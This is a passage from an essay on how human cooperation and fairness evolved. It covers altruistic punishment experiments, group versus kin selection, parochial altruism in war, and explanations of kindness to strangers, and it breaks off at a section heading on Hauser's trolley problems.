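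Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, meaning punishment that the punisher gives up something to impose, with no material gain in return. Players reported strong anger when they imagined a group member paying in far less than the rest, and brain-imaging studies suggest that people enjoy punishing those who break the rules. A fine can be altruistic in the biologist's sense because it benefits the reformed cheat's later partners, even if the person who imposes it wants only to see the cheat suffer.

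Punishment is also expensive. In the example, the four players together hold 128 units if all contribute, 116 if one cheats and 92 after the fines. Sigmund notes that average income in the Zurich experiment was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, though fines should become rare once most players contribute. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) tested 360 versions of the game on about 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent, depending on factors such as whether players could talk to each other.

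### The contributor who leaves it to others

Suppose one of the three contributors leaves the punishing to the other two. She keeps her 24 while they fall to 22. The cheat now loses only 12 and ends with 32, exactly what he would have had by contributing, so the punishment no longer deters him. Researchers call her a second-order free rider, someone who contributes to the pot but not to punishing cheats. Punishment seems only to move the puzzle from why people contribute to why they punish, because selection should favour people like her over punishers, and then favour cheats once the punishers have gone.

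Sigmund separates the problem of how punishers get started from the problem of how they persist. A lone punisher in a group with three cheats contributes 20, gets 8 back, spends 6 to fine the cheats, and finishes with 2. Each cheat finishes with 22 even after being fined. The habit of punishing would have to be common before it benefited anyone who had it.

Keeping punishers is easier because when nearly everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish. If one player in a hundred cheats, a contributor meets 0.03 cheats per round on average. If she spends 2 units punishing each one, she spends 0.06 units per round, compared with earnings of about 32. Selection against punishers is then very weak, and almost any small advantage could offset it. Without such an advantage, contributors who never punish slowly become more common until there are too few punishers to deter cheats. Punishing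 those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because it creates a third kind of free rider, who punishes cheats but not non-punishers. Sigmund adds that experiments have found no evidence that people punish non-punishers.

### How punishing might repay itself

The Zurich design deliberately removed one benefit of punishment, that the cheat may contribute to the punisher's own group afterwards. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes this effect from simply lowering the cheat's fitness. In the game above, a reformed cheat who pays in 20 brings each of the others 8 per round. One contributor acting alone could spend 5 to take 15 from the cheat, which makes cheating unprofitable, and would recover her money after one more round with the reformed cheat. She would still prefer somebody else to do it, but if nobody else will, punishing is better for her than putting up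 with the cheat.

People in a band stayed together for years, so anger at cheats could have benefited those who felt it, and the students' fines would be one of Dawkins's misfirings. The philosopher Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, thinks critics of the experiments are wrong to argue this, because players behave differently in games with strangers and games they will repeat. That shows they understand the rules, but they could still feel the anger, just as people who know about the pill still feel desire.

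Punishment may also benefit the punisher by impressing onlookers. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that punishing selfishness is a signal of trustworthiness. The signal works if punishing is, on balance, less of a sacrifice for people who have reason to be trustworthy, perhaps because they expect long dealings with their neighbours and gain from deterring cheats among them. In the experiments, a bystander could pay to punish a selfish player, and another person then decided how much money to entrust to the bystander. People trusted punishers more, and punishers returned more. When bystanders could help the victim instead, they punished less, and punishing became a weaker sign of good character. This suggests that helping is the stronger signal and that people punish to impress mainly when they cannot help. The idea partly explains why people are indignant about wrongs done to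 strangers, which the four routes to helping left unclear.

Reputation can also replace much of the punishment. Sigmund describes an experiment that added rounds to the public goods game in which players could give money to one another, knowing who had contributed to the pot. They could hurt a free rider at no cost to themselves by giving him nothing. Players imposed fewer fines than in the game without these rounds and aimed them more accurately at free riders, and the fines raised contributions by considerably more.

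A third possibility is that people punish as a group. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveys how foragers and other small societies without chiefs deal with men who try to dominate the rest. They criticise the bully, make fun of him and ignore his orders. If he persists, they may shun him or drive him out, and very occasionally they kill him. In one case among the !Kung of the Kalahari, reported by the anthropologist Richard Lee, the men of a camp shot a repeated killer with poisoned arrows. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body, so that everybody shared the responsibility. Acting together also reduces the risk to each person. If confronting a bully carries a total risk of 6 units, shared equally, three people face a risk of 2 each and thirty face 0.2 each. Anyone who stays at home still avoids that 0.2, but even a slight loss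 of reputation would outweigh it.

Players in modern experiments also like to share the burden of punishing cheats. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between fining cheats themselves and paying in advance for a hired sheriff, whose wages were due even when nobody cheated. Most chose the sheriff, as long as contributors who did not pay for punishment were also punished. This fits Boehm's picture of collective action, though a hired sheriff is closer to a modern police force than to anything in a foraging band.

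The fourth proposal, which makes little use of punishment, comes from Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2013 that fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. Suppose two equally able hunters catch 12 units of meat together, and either could easily find another partner who would split it evenly. A hunter who offers his partner 4 loses him to someone who offers 6, and a hunter who offers 8 gives up more than he needs to. Selection therefore favours an even split. If one partner reliably contributes twice as much as the other, she can find people willing to give her 8, and the fair division becomes 8 and 4. Unlike the accounts built on punishment, this one explains why people think shares should match contributions. Similarly, *The restorative logic of punishment* (2012) argues that people punish to restore fairness between offender and victim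 rather than to support cooperation in the group.

The argument works only if partners have similar alternatives. If one man owns the only canoe and ten others want to fish, he can keep most of the catch and still find a crew. Most people would call that taking advantage, so their sense of fairness doesn't simply reflect what each person could get elsewhere. Baumard, André and Sperber answer that in ancestral bands the alternatives were usually about equal, and that selection built a general disposition to treat people impartially, which people apply even when they could get away with taking more. This is plausible, but it rests on the same guesswork about ancestral life as Dawkins's case.

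Other researchers, including Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, appeal to the selection of customs. People tend to copy both common and successful behaviour. In the example, a punisher is only 0.06 units worse off where nearly everyone punishes cheats, so a mild tendency to conform could preserve the custom. Groups with useful customs may then grow or absorb their neighbours. This is a kind of group selection, but easier to defend than the genetic kind, because newcomers who adopt local customs do not erase the differences between groups as interbreeding would.

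Sigmund notes that conformity protects customs that are already common and hinders new ones, so it doesn't explain how punishing began. Costly punishment can also sustain rules that benefit nobody, according to a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that Guala cites. A community may keep a bad rule simply because an aggressive gang punishes anyone who breaks it. Competition between groups might remove the worst rules, but it would favour whatever made a group strong, and a strong group can still treat some of its members very unfairly.

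Theorists have not settled on one explanation for how the punishment of cheats evolved. According to *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, models solve the problems of cheating and unpaid policing together when something else, such as reputation or group selection, already favours cooperation. Sigmund describes models in which punishers emerge from a population of cheats if people can decline to join the common project. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) looks for conditions that ease the problem when the return on the shared pot depends on the mix of strategies in the group. Punishment probably helped to extend cooperation but is unlikely to have started it.

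### Fair shares in different societies

If selection had given everyone the same idea of a fair share, people everywhere should divide money in much the same way. Researchers have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a second player part of a sum of money. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who turns down 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to stop the other player getting 80. According to Sigmund, about two thirds of offers in modern societies are between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. Guala reports that in North America and western Europe players reject offers of 30 per cent or less about half the time.

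In 2005 Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists reported results from 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to nearly 60 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters. Machiguenga players accepted almost every offer, even very low ones. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half, which the researchers linked to a local custom that a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. In Lamalera, men hunt in large crews and divide each whale by elaborate rules.

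No society behaved as if everyone cared only about money, since even the Machiguenga offered far more than the minimum. But people in different places had quite different ideas of an acceptable offer. How much people bought and sold in markets and how much they gained by working with people outside the family explained a substantial part of the variation between societies. Differences of age, sex or wealth between individuals did not consistently explain their choices. The players may have treated a strange game as an example of something familiar, so their offers may reflect local habits of sharing more than an underlying instinct.

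Societies also differ in whom they punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using the payoffs described above and keeping groups together for ten rounds. In every city, students fined group members who contributed less than they did. In some cities they also fined members who contributed as much or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. Boston students did this least and Muscat students most.

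In Melbourne the average contribution rose from 4.9 units without fines to 14.1 with them, and in Boston from 9.3 to 18. In Athens and Riyadh it was slightly lower with fines, falling from 6.4 to 5.7 and from 7.6 to 6.9. Fines raised contributions with at least weak statistical significance in 11 of the 16 cities, and contributions were lower in cities where students punished generous players more. Earlier experiments in the United States and western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation, so researchers who had studied only those places could easily have mistaken a local result for human nature.

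Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. In most cities, players who had been fined in one round tended to fine generous players more in the next, though the pattern was clear in only about half of them. Players did not know who had fined them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people thought tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging easier to justify. They suggest other motives, including a wish to dominate and resentment of do-gooders.

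A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot establish the direction of causation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied how many other players cooperated. People punished cooperators more when cooperation was common, which is the reverse of the pattern across cities. The pattern across cities may therefore arise because antisocial punishment discourages people from contributing. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, confirmed in southern Europe that such fines damage cooperation in the ordinary game. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, the option to fine substantially raised contributions and left people better off.

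### Punishment outside the laboratory

Guala accepts that these games measure feelings that players bring to the laboratory, which he calls the narrow reading. His main objection is to the wide reading, on which the games reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in real communities. He finds no evidence that small egalitarian societies rely on individuals who punish cheats at a loss to themselves, and he says that several authors who claim otherwise cite studies, including Boehm's, that do not support them. Such societies do have sanctions, but ridicule or refusing to share puts little burden on the punisher. Historians who have studied common land and similar resources typically find institutions that coordinate punishment and keep the burden on punishers small.

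Several replies appeared in the same journal. Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, argues that the field evidence is harder to interpret than Guala allows, and that concern for others probably plays a part outside the laboratory too. Barclay (2012), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of punishment and strong reciprocity*, accuses him of confusing what triggers punishment with why it evolved. Barclay has a point, since a person may punish purely out of anger even if punishing has generally benefited those who do it. But the researchers Guala criticises made the wide claim themselves. In his response, *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala (2012) accepts that people have these motives and denies only that anyone has shown that they sustain cooperation in everyday life.

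Guala found no natural field experiments on costly punishment, but some have been done since. In a 2014 experiment by Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach, actors broke everyday rules in front of strangers. Some bystanders objected directly, and some punished the offender by withholding help. Fewer objected directly when they could withhold help. Strangers did not reward those who spoke up, which is some evidence against the idea that punishing earns trust, although a single encounter leaves little time to benefit from a reputation. In a study of daily life by Catherine Molho and colleagues (2020), 257 people reported about 1,500 violations of social rules. They were more likely to confront an offender when they were the victims or had more power, and more likely to gossip when they had less power.

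These findings support Guala on how much people will give up to punish, and his critics on whether they punish at all. People do punish strangers, but they prefer methods that take little effort and carry little risk, as natural selection would lead us to expect. Among the newer field studies, *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* finds that members of real co-operatives match one another's contributions. But members of such groups often know each other already, so their behaviour can't show how far fairness extends among strangers.

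### How much of the sense of fairness selection explains

Selection explains resentment at being cheated better than it explains the wish not to cheat. Hetzer and Sornette simulated initially selfish agents playing the public goods game over many generations. The agents evolved a dislike of coming off worse than others relative to what they had contributed, and as a result they fined low contributors about as heavily as Western students do. The simulation allowed agents to fine only those who had contributed less than themselves, so it could not have produced the revenge seen in Athens. The dislike also applied only to coming off worse, so someone with no other sense of fairness would resent a landlord who overcharged her but would willingly overcharge a tenant.

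Experiments suggest that willingness to punish cheats is separate from willingness to cooperate. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* first sorted students in Nottingham by whether they tended to match other people's contributions or contribute nothing. In a single round of the public goods game, the habitual free riders punished just as much as the cooperators did. Willingness to punish cheats is therefore poor evidence of honesty, at least when people will not play with each other again.

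Partner choice, guilt and concern for reputation can explain why people limit their own claims as well as resent those of others, though the evidence that these traits evolved for that purpose is more indirect. Natural selection has probably made people care strongly about who gets what, become angry easily over it and feel some unease when they take too much. What they consider a fair share, and whether they resent generous people, depend far more on local custom and institutions.

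Why people punish and whom it is right to punish are separate questions. A student in Boston who fines a free rider and a student in Athens who takes revenge on a contributor may both be acting on anger that helped their ancestors, but most people would say that only the free rider deserved to be punished.

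## From loyalty to the band to kindness to strangers

Bands that shared food and shamed their cheats sometimes fought their neighbours, and Charles Darwin thought that such fights helped to make people loyal and brave. In *The Descent of Man*, he imagined two tribes competing for the same country. If one had more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members", who warned and defended each other, it would defeat the other and spread, until a tribe with still more of these qualities defeated it in turn. Darwin also saw that people who thought murder and robbery infamous within their own tribe thought nothing of committing them against another.

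Darwin raised the main difficulty himself. A man who would die rather than betray his comrades often leaves no children, and the bravest men die in larger numbers because they are always at the front. Selection within a tribe should therefore make courage rarer. Darwin suggested two answers. First, men would learn that those who help others usually receive help in return, a "low motive" that could still lead to a habit of kindness. The second and stronger influence was the love of praise and dread of blame. A man who died for glory might do his tribe more good by his example than by having children who inherited his character. Repayment and reputation are both on Dawkins's list, but Darwin also thought that habits practised for many generations become hereditary, which biologists no longer believe.

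Darwin concluded that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but give the tribe an immense advantage over its rivals. In *The descent of Edward Wilson* (Prospect, 2012), Dawkins reviewed a book by Edward O. Wilson, who had come to prefer group selection to kin selection. Dawkins called Darwin's argument "one anomalous passage" in a body of work that otherwise treats selection as acting between individuals. But Darwin makes the argument twice in the same chapter, so it was hardly a slip.

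Dawkins had explained his own objection to group selection in a Harvard lecture, *The Science of Religion* (Dawkins 2003). He imagined a tribe that worships a god of battles and believes that martyrs go straight to paradise. Its men fight fearlessly, so it wins its wars, takes its neighbours' cattle and women, and founds daughter tribes with the same god. But one warrior would rather let the others become martyrs. Their courage still puts him on the winning side, and unlike them he survives to have children. Dawkins accepts that group selection can happen in principle, but he thinks selection between individuals usually outweighs it because individuals replace one another much faster than groups do.

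Dawkins had made the same point in 1976 about a "selfish rebel" in a group of altruists. David Sloan Wilson, no relation to Edward, replies in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* that this describes the two opposing forces well enough but doesn't prove that one is stronger, because that depends on the numbers.

### Two groups of a hundred

Sober and David Sloan Wilson give a numerical example in *Unto Others* (1998). Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, reproduces the example and criticises their interpretation. A population of 200, half of them altruists, splits into two groups of 100, with 20 altruists in one and 80 in the other. Everybody starts with an expected 10 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 of these and provides a benefit of 5 offspring, which the other 99 members of the group share equally.

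| | Group with 20 altruists | Group with 80 altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Size of the next generation | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists' share before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Altruists' share after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Dawkins's warrior is right about his own group, since in both groups a non-altruist has about 1.05 more offspring than an altruist and the altruists' share falls. Across the whole population, though, the average altruist has more offspring, because most altruists live in the generous group and most non-altruists live in the other. The generous group grows enough faster to outweigh the altruists' losses within each group.

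The gain lasts only if the groups merge and then split into new groups with unequal shares of altruists. If the two groups never mix and keep growing by the same rules, the altruists' share of the total climbs for eight generations, to about 59 per cent, as the generous group outgrows the other. It then falls towards zero as non-altruists take over the generous group as well. If the groups merge but split evenly, with 51.6 per cent altruists in each, the altruists' share drops to about 49.5 per cent in a single generation, erasing the gain.

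For altruism to last, then, groups must keep merging and re-forming with uneven shares of altruists. With these fitness effects, altruism is favoured only if at least 73 of the 100 altruists are in one group. If people joined groups of 100 at random, nearly all the groups would have between 40 and 60 altruists, so something other than chance has to bring altruists together in each generation.

### Kin selection under another name

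Dawkins complains that much of what biologists call group selection "turns out to be either kin selection or reciprocal altruism", and the example illustrates his point. On average, 67.7 per cent of an altruist's companions are altruists, compared with 32.3 per cent of a non-altruist's, a difference of 0.354. Multiplying this difference by the benefit of 5 gives 1.77, which exceeds the cost of 1. This is Hamilton's rule, with 0.354 in place of relatedness.

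According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton himself said in the 1970s that relatedness should be replaced with a more general measure of how far helpers and recipients share genes, whether through family ties or not. The encyclopedia also describes the newer kind of group selection as mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. Common descent is one way to direct help to other helpers. Tit for tat is another, because its players soon stop helping anyone who doesn't help them.

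Dawkins also objects that groups, unlike genes, do not copy themselves, and he thinks people confuse group selection with the ordinary benefits of company. Penguins huddle because each one is warmer that way, and none makes a sacrifice. Sober and Wilson say that selection between groups overpowers selection within them. Gildenhuys objects that their calculations include no value for the fitness of a group, only for the fitness of the altruists and non-altruists in each. Generous groups also do not produce new generous groups, because their members return to the common pool.

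These criticisms of the label are fair, but they do not make the arithmetic wrong. David Sloan Wilson answers that genes are what gets copied whether altruism wins or loses, so that fact settles nothing. Dawkins's way of describing these cases still has defenders. In 2026 the historian Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that *The Selfish Gene* was outdated. *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50*, by the biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), defends the book and attributes the spread of genes that help copies of themselves in relatives or groupmates to kin selection or reciprocal altruism.

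Edward O. Wilson went much further, claiming that the mathematics of kin selection was unsound. Dawkins replied that more than 140 biologists had criticised the 2010 paper in which Wilson, Nowak and Corina Tarnita made that case. Scholars dispute whether the two men disagree about facts or only about words. In *Long Live Group Selection*, the philosophers Shavit and Millstein think the two disagree about what produced colonies of ants and bees, and that broad definitions of kin selection and group selection hide this. To understand human kindness, it is more useful to ask what brought helpers together than what to call the process.

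If family ties alone sorted people into groups, group selection would add nothing to Dawkins's four routes. Dawkins claims that most members of a band were kin, but The Brains Blog's *Cultural inclusive fitness?* cites studies of living hunter-gatherers by Kim Hill and colleagues, which suggest that people move between bands so often that relatedness within them is very low. This weakens the argument from kinship. It equally weakens the argument for selection between genetically different bands, because people who move take their genes with them.

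### Customs that keep tribes different

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, accept that movement between groups defeats Darwin's explanation if the groups differ in their genes, but they think it can work if the groups differ in their customs. In Highland New Guinea, wars fairly often destroy a clan, but most of its members survive and join other groups. Suppose that 80 of a clan's 100 members carry a gene for cooperation, and 50 refugees arrive, 10 of whom carry it. The share of carriers falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If cooperation is a custom instead, the newcomers or their children learn it, and the clan stays about as cooperative as before.

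Conformity and the punishment of rule-breakers help keep customs apart in this way. Richerson and colleagues' best historical case concerns two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, the Nuer and the Dinka. The Nuer's rules about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, helped them maintain larger tribes, so they could send more men into battle. They expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka survived and became Nuer. Still, the custom that spread in this case made a tribe bigger, which is not the same as making its members kinder.

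According to the genetic part of the theory, once groups had rules, people who could not learn them or control their tempers risked exile, execution and trouble finding a mate. Those who learned quickly and felt shame did better. Their descendants could then live by more demanding rules, which gave a further advantage to people with the same abilities. Richerson and colleagues call the result "tribal social instincts" and compare them to the inborn basis of language. People are born ready to belong to a tribe, but they have to learn who else belongs to it, what they owe those people, and how to treat everybody else.

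On this theory, the instincts evolved in groups far smaller than a modern state, and genes have had too little time to change much since farming began about 10,000 years ago. Large societies rely instead on "work-arounds", institutions that put tribal feelings to use among people who will never meet. One example would be an army that divides its recruits into regiments, each with its own badge and history.

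The evidence for the early part of this story is thin. Richerson and colleagues admit that archaeology permits only weak inferences about how ancient people organised themselves, and they warn against treating any living society as typical of the past. But their examples suggest that loyalty could extend well beyond the band. The Shoshone of the American Great Basin spent most of the year foraging in single families, yet kept the peace among themselves over a huge area and could raise war parties of several hundred to contest hunting grounds. In *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, Richerson and Henrich (2012) call the role of these processes in early human populations the most persistent controversy in the field. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) argue that if inherited systems of rules organise human cooperation, no rival theory clearly explains it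 completely without selection between cultures, though they could not say precisely how much that selection contributes.

### Altruism and war

Theories of this kind usually take war for granted, but Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tried to explain it as well. They simulated 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 members per generation. Every individual inherited two traits, which made them either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them, which Choi and Bowles call parochial. Only the parochial altruists fought, because tolerant people were not hostile to other groups and parochial non-altruists would not risk death for their own.

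Altruism and parochialism both put a person at a disadvantage within the group. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to create a benefit of 0.02, which the 26 members share, so less than 0.001 of it comes back. A tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of a friendly neighbouring group, or 0.02 if there are 20 of them, and a parochial person misses this gain. Parochial altruists bear both losses and may also die in battle. Choi and Bowles found that in nearly every situation a parochial altruist who stopped being one would leave more descendants, even allowing for the greater risk that his group would lose a war. The prudent warrior in Dawkins's lecture therefore has the same advantage in their model.

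Fighters persist because of which groups go to war with each other. When two groups are hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between their shares of fighters. If fighters make up 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, the chance is 30 per cent. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, three quarters of the remaining losers die too, and the winners' offspring take their places. Evenly matched groups rarely go to war, so wars tend to be between groups with many fighters and groups with few. A fighter's courage therefore mostly benefits other fighters and mostly harms people who aren't fighters. This is the uneven sorting of Sober and Wilson's example, but here conflict between the groups produces it.

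The simulated population was peaceful or warlike most of the time and switched abruptly between the two, sometimes within 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the peaceful condition, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike condition, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread without the other. The amount of killing required was not implausible, since war killed 3.6 per cent of each generation in the warlike condition, less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated from archaeology and studies of living foragers.

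In the model, larger groups or more migration made fighters rarer. A second version, in which the victors kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors, favoured fighters even more. But neither version matches the New Guinea clans, whose defeated members find homes in other groups. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They claim only that such genes, if they existed, could have evolved together in this way. They add that teaching can redirect or even override human hostility to outsiders.

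Choi and Bowles's model fills a gap in Dawkins's account. His four routes explain why people would favour family and partners and be generous in front of an audience, but not why they would risk their lives attacking outsiders. If Choi and Bowles are right, loyalty and hostility spread because each made the other advantageous. That is awkward for anyone who wants to base a moral code on loyalty while rejecting hostility, and it makes kindness to outsiders harder to explain.

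### The cuckoo in the nest

Dawkins asks why people are still surprisingly good to each other, sometimes even to members of other groups, when most now live in cities among strangers they will never meet again. He argues that selection doesn't make animals aware of what is good for their genes, but gives them rules of thumb that usually work. A reed warbler feeds anything that squawks and gapes in its nest. This rule normally keeps its own chicks alive, but if a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the warbler works itself to exhaustion feeding a chick of another species. Dawkins suggests that human kindness to strangers is a similar misfiring. In ancestral times, he says, people could be altruistic only towards close kin and those likely to return the favour, and the rule of thumb that evolved then now extends to strangers.

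Dawkins thinks the urge to adopt a child is an even closer parallel to kindness towards strangers. His third comparison is with a couple on the pill. Knowing that a weeping stranger can never repay us doesn't reduce our pity, just as using contraception doesn't reduce the couple's desire. He calls both pity and desire "blessed, precious mistakes", and insists that "misfiring" describes what happens to genes and is not an insult to compassion. Darwin similarly thought that the aid people give to the helpless was mainly an incidental result of sympathy, which had evolved for life in a tribe, and that nobody could suppress this sympathy without damaging the noblest part of human nature.

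The three comparisons are not equally good. Cuckoos have exploited small birds for a very long time, and in several species the parents throw out eggs that look wrong. The cuckoo therefore shows both that a rule can misfire and that selection works against misfirings that do enough harm. If kindness to strangers reduced reproductive success throughout human prehistory, people should have evolved some resistance to it. The pill avoids this difficulty because it dates from about 1960, too recently for selection to have responded.

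Adoption only partly fits Dawkins's description. Couples who adopt an unrelated baby through an agency do fit it. But in a 1980 study of adoption in Oceania, the anthropologist Joan Silk found that people mostly adopted the children of close relatives, as Hamilton's rule would predict. Where people can adopt a nephew or a grandchild, the parental urge seems to direct care to kin fairly well.

So a lot depends on whether ancestral people met only kin and neighbours. Hill's low figures for relatedness count against the claim about kin, and the Shoshone's wide circle of acquaintances and the refugees of New Guinea give reason to doubt the claim about neighbours. If ancestral people regularly met strangers, natural selection had ample opportunity to favour caution towards them.

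### Three rival explanations

Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed in 2011 that such care would itself make people generous. Ancestral people may have met strangers often, but they could seldom be certain of never seeing a particular stranger again. Suppose, in the sharing game of the earlier sections, that the stranger plays tit for tat. If there is only one meeting, sharing loses 1 unit compared with keeping the food. If there are ten meetings, sharing throughout brings 20 units, against 3 for never sharing, so wrongly assuming a single meeting loses 17. Sharing is the better choice whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is above one in eighteen. Delton and colleagues simulated agents who received unreliable signs of whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when the signs pointed to a single meeting.

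This resembles misfiring, except that Dawkins's rule was right in the past and is wrong now, while the rule of Delton and colleagues was often wrong even in the past. Selection still favoured their rule because the occasional loss was small. The calculation also assumes that the stranger is willing to cooperate. If only one stranger in four is, a sharer also risks 1 unit with each of the other three, and sharing is the better bet only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above about one in four.

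Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich had answered an earlier form of the argument in 2003. They pointed out that people distinguish a single meeting from a relationship. In experiments, people cooperate more with partners they will meet again, and in the ultimatum game they reject more low offers when future partners will learn what they accepted. Fehr and Henrich argued that if people can make this distinction and adjust to it, the kindness that remains in single meetings does not come from a failure to notice the difference. They also thought that ancestral people had dealt with strangers often enough, and with enough at stake, to need this ability.

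The objection is strong against the idea that people treat everyone as a neighbour by mistake. It is weaker against Delton and colleagues, whose agents also respond to signs of whether they will meet again, but don't become completely selfish. However, their result depends on their model's assumptions. In 2014 Matthew Zefferman showed that cooperation in single meetings did not reliably evolve if agents could use strategies other than tit for tat, and in 2017 Jonas Zimmermann and Charles Efferson found the same when agents could change their behaviour as they learned more about how long a relationship would last.

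A second rival explanation attributes kindness to strangers mainly to institutions. In 2010 Henrich and a large team reported three games played in 15 populations, from foragers and herders to wage-earners in Missouri. They measured each person's involvement in markets by the share of the household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. People who bought more of their food gave anonymous strangers a larger share of the money. In most of the comparisons, followers of a world religion (here Christianity or Islam) also gave more. A fully bought diet and a world religion together were associated with offers about 20 percentage points higher in the dictator and ultimatum games than no bought food and a local religion. People in larger communities punished unfair offers more. The researchers concluded that kindness to strangers reflects rules that have developed over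 recent history as well as an inborn psychology. According to *Culture‐Gene Coevolution*, theories that leave out cultural evolution cannot meet the main challenges in explaining large-scale cooperation.

These are correlations, so the link between fairness and trade may arise because fair-minded people find it easier to trade. The comparison with religion is awkward for some of Dawkins's readers, but it doesn't show whether any religion is true, and the same experiments also link fairness to buying goods.

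The third explanation combines the two oldest ideas in the dispute, repeated dealings and competition between groups. Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr reported in *Nature* in 2024 that neither alone reliably produced cooperation in their models. Repeated dealings failed because of strategies that most models leave out, in which a player answers small favours with slightly larger ones but large favours with smaller ones. Such players reduce cooperation without openly cheating. Competition between groups failed because the groups soon became alike, and because cooperative groups often ended up competing with each other. When Efferson and colleagues combined the two, cooperation flourished. Group competition kept the harmful strategies in check, and the agents typically evolved to return favours generously within their own group and grudgingly outside it.

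The four explanations lead to different expectations about what someone will give to an anonymous stranger.

| Explanation | The giver is sure they will never meet again | The giver comes from a society with few markets | The stranger belongs to another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiring rule of thumb | Gives about as much as before | Gives about as much | Gives if the need is plain to see |
| Good bet under uncertainty | Gives less, but rarely nothing | Gives less only if new acquaintances seldom last | Gives less if outsiders seldom return |
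| Rules and institutions | Gives what local custom asks | Gives much less | Depends on whom the custom covers |
| Repeated dealings and group competition | Still gives to the home group | No clear expectation | Gives much less |

The misfiring explanation, at least in its simple form, does worst in the first column, because people do adjust their giving to the chance of meeting again. Dawkins can reply that he was talking about the feeling, and that people may pity a stranger as much as a neighbour but act on it less. That is plausible, but then something other than pity must determine how much they give. In the second column, the results from Henrich's team support the explanation based on institutions.

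In an experiment in Papua New Guinea by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006), which Choi and Bowles also discuss, people gave more to members of their own language group and punished ungenerous players more severely when the victim came from that group. Efferson and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment there, with cooperative reciprocity inside the group and uncooperative reciprocity outside it. Both Efferson and colleagues and Choi and Bowles would predict this pattern. But Highland New Guinea has a long history of war between small groups, so both theories should do well there, and city-dwellers elsewhere might behave differently.

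In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues ran a test much like the wallet on the railway platform. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 apparently lost wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, museums and other public places in cities across 40 countries, then waited to see whether anyone would email the owner. The share of recipients who did varied from under a fifth in some countries to about three quarters in others, which again suggests that local rules matter. Some of the gap may reflect email habits, because a later study in China found that many people had kept the wallet safe without emailing the owner.

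In nearly every country, people were more likely to report a wallet when it contained money. Overall, 51 per cent reported a wallet with about 13 dollars in it, and 40 per cent reported an empty one. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried about 94 dollars, and 72 per cent reported those wallets. This is hard to explain as a bet on future dealings, since the finder gains more by keeping a fuller wallet. Pity for the owner explains it more easily, and so does Cohn and colleagues' own view that people dislike thinking of themselves as thieves.

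## How universal and how inborn moral feelings are

Like Cohn's wallet study, research on moral judgement keeps finding a common tendency whose strength varies greatly from place to place. If moral feelings evolved by natural selection, they should appear in every culture, in children too young to have been taught them, and in simpler forms in related animals. Such evidence can strengthen or weaken Dawkins's explanation, but it can't settle the matter alone, because an evolved morality might develop late, as beards do, or be unique to humans, as language is among apes.

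### Hauser's trolleys

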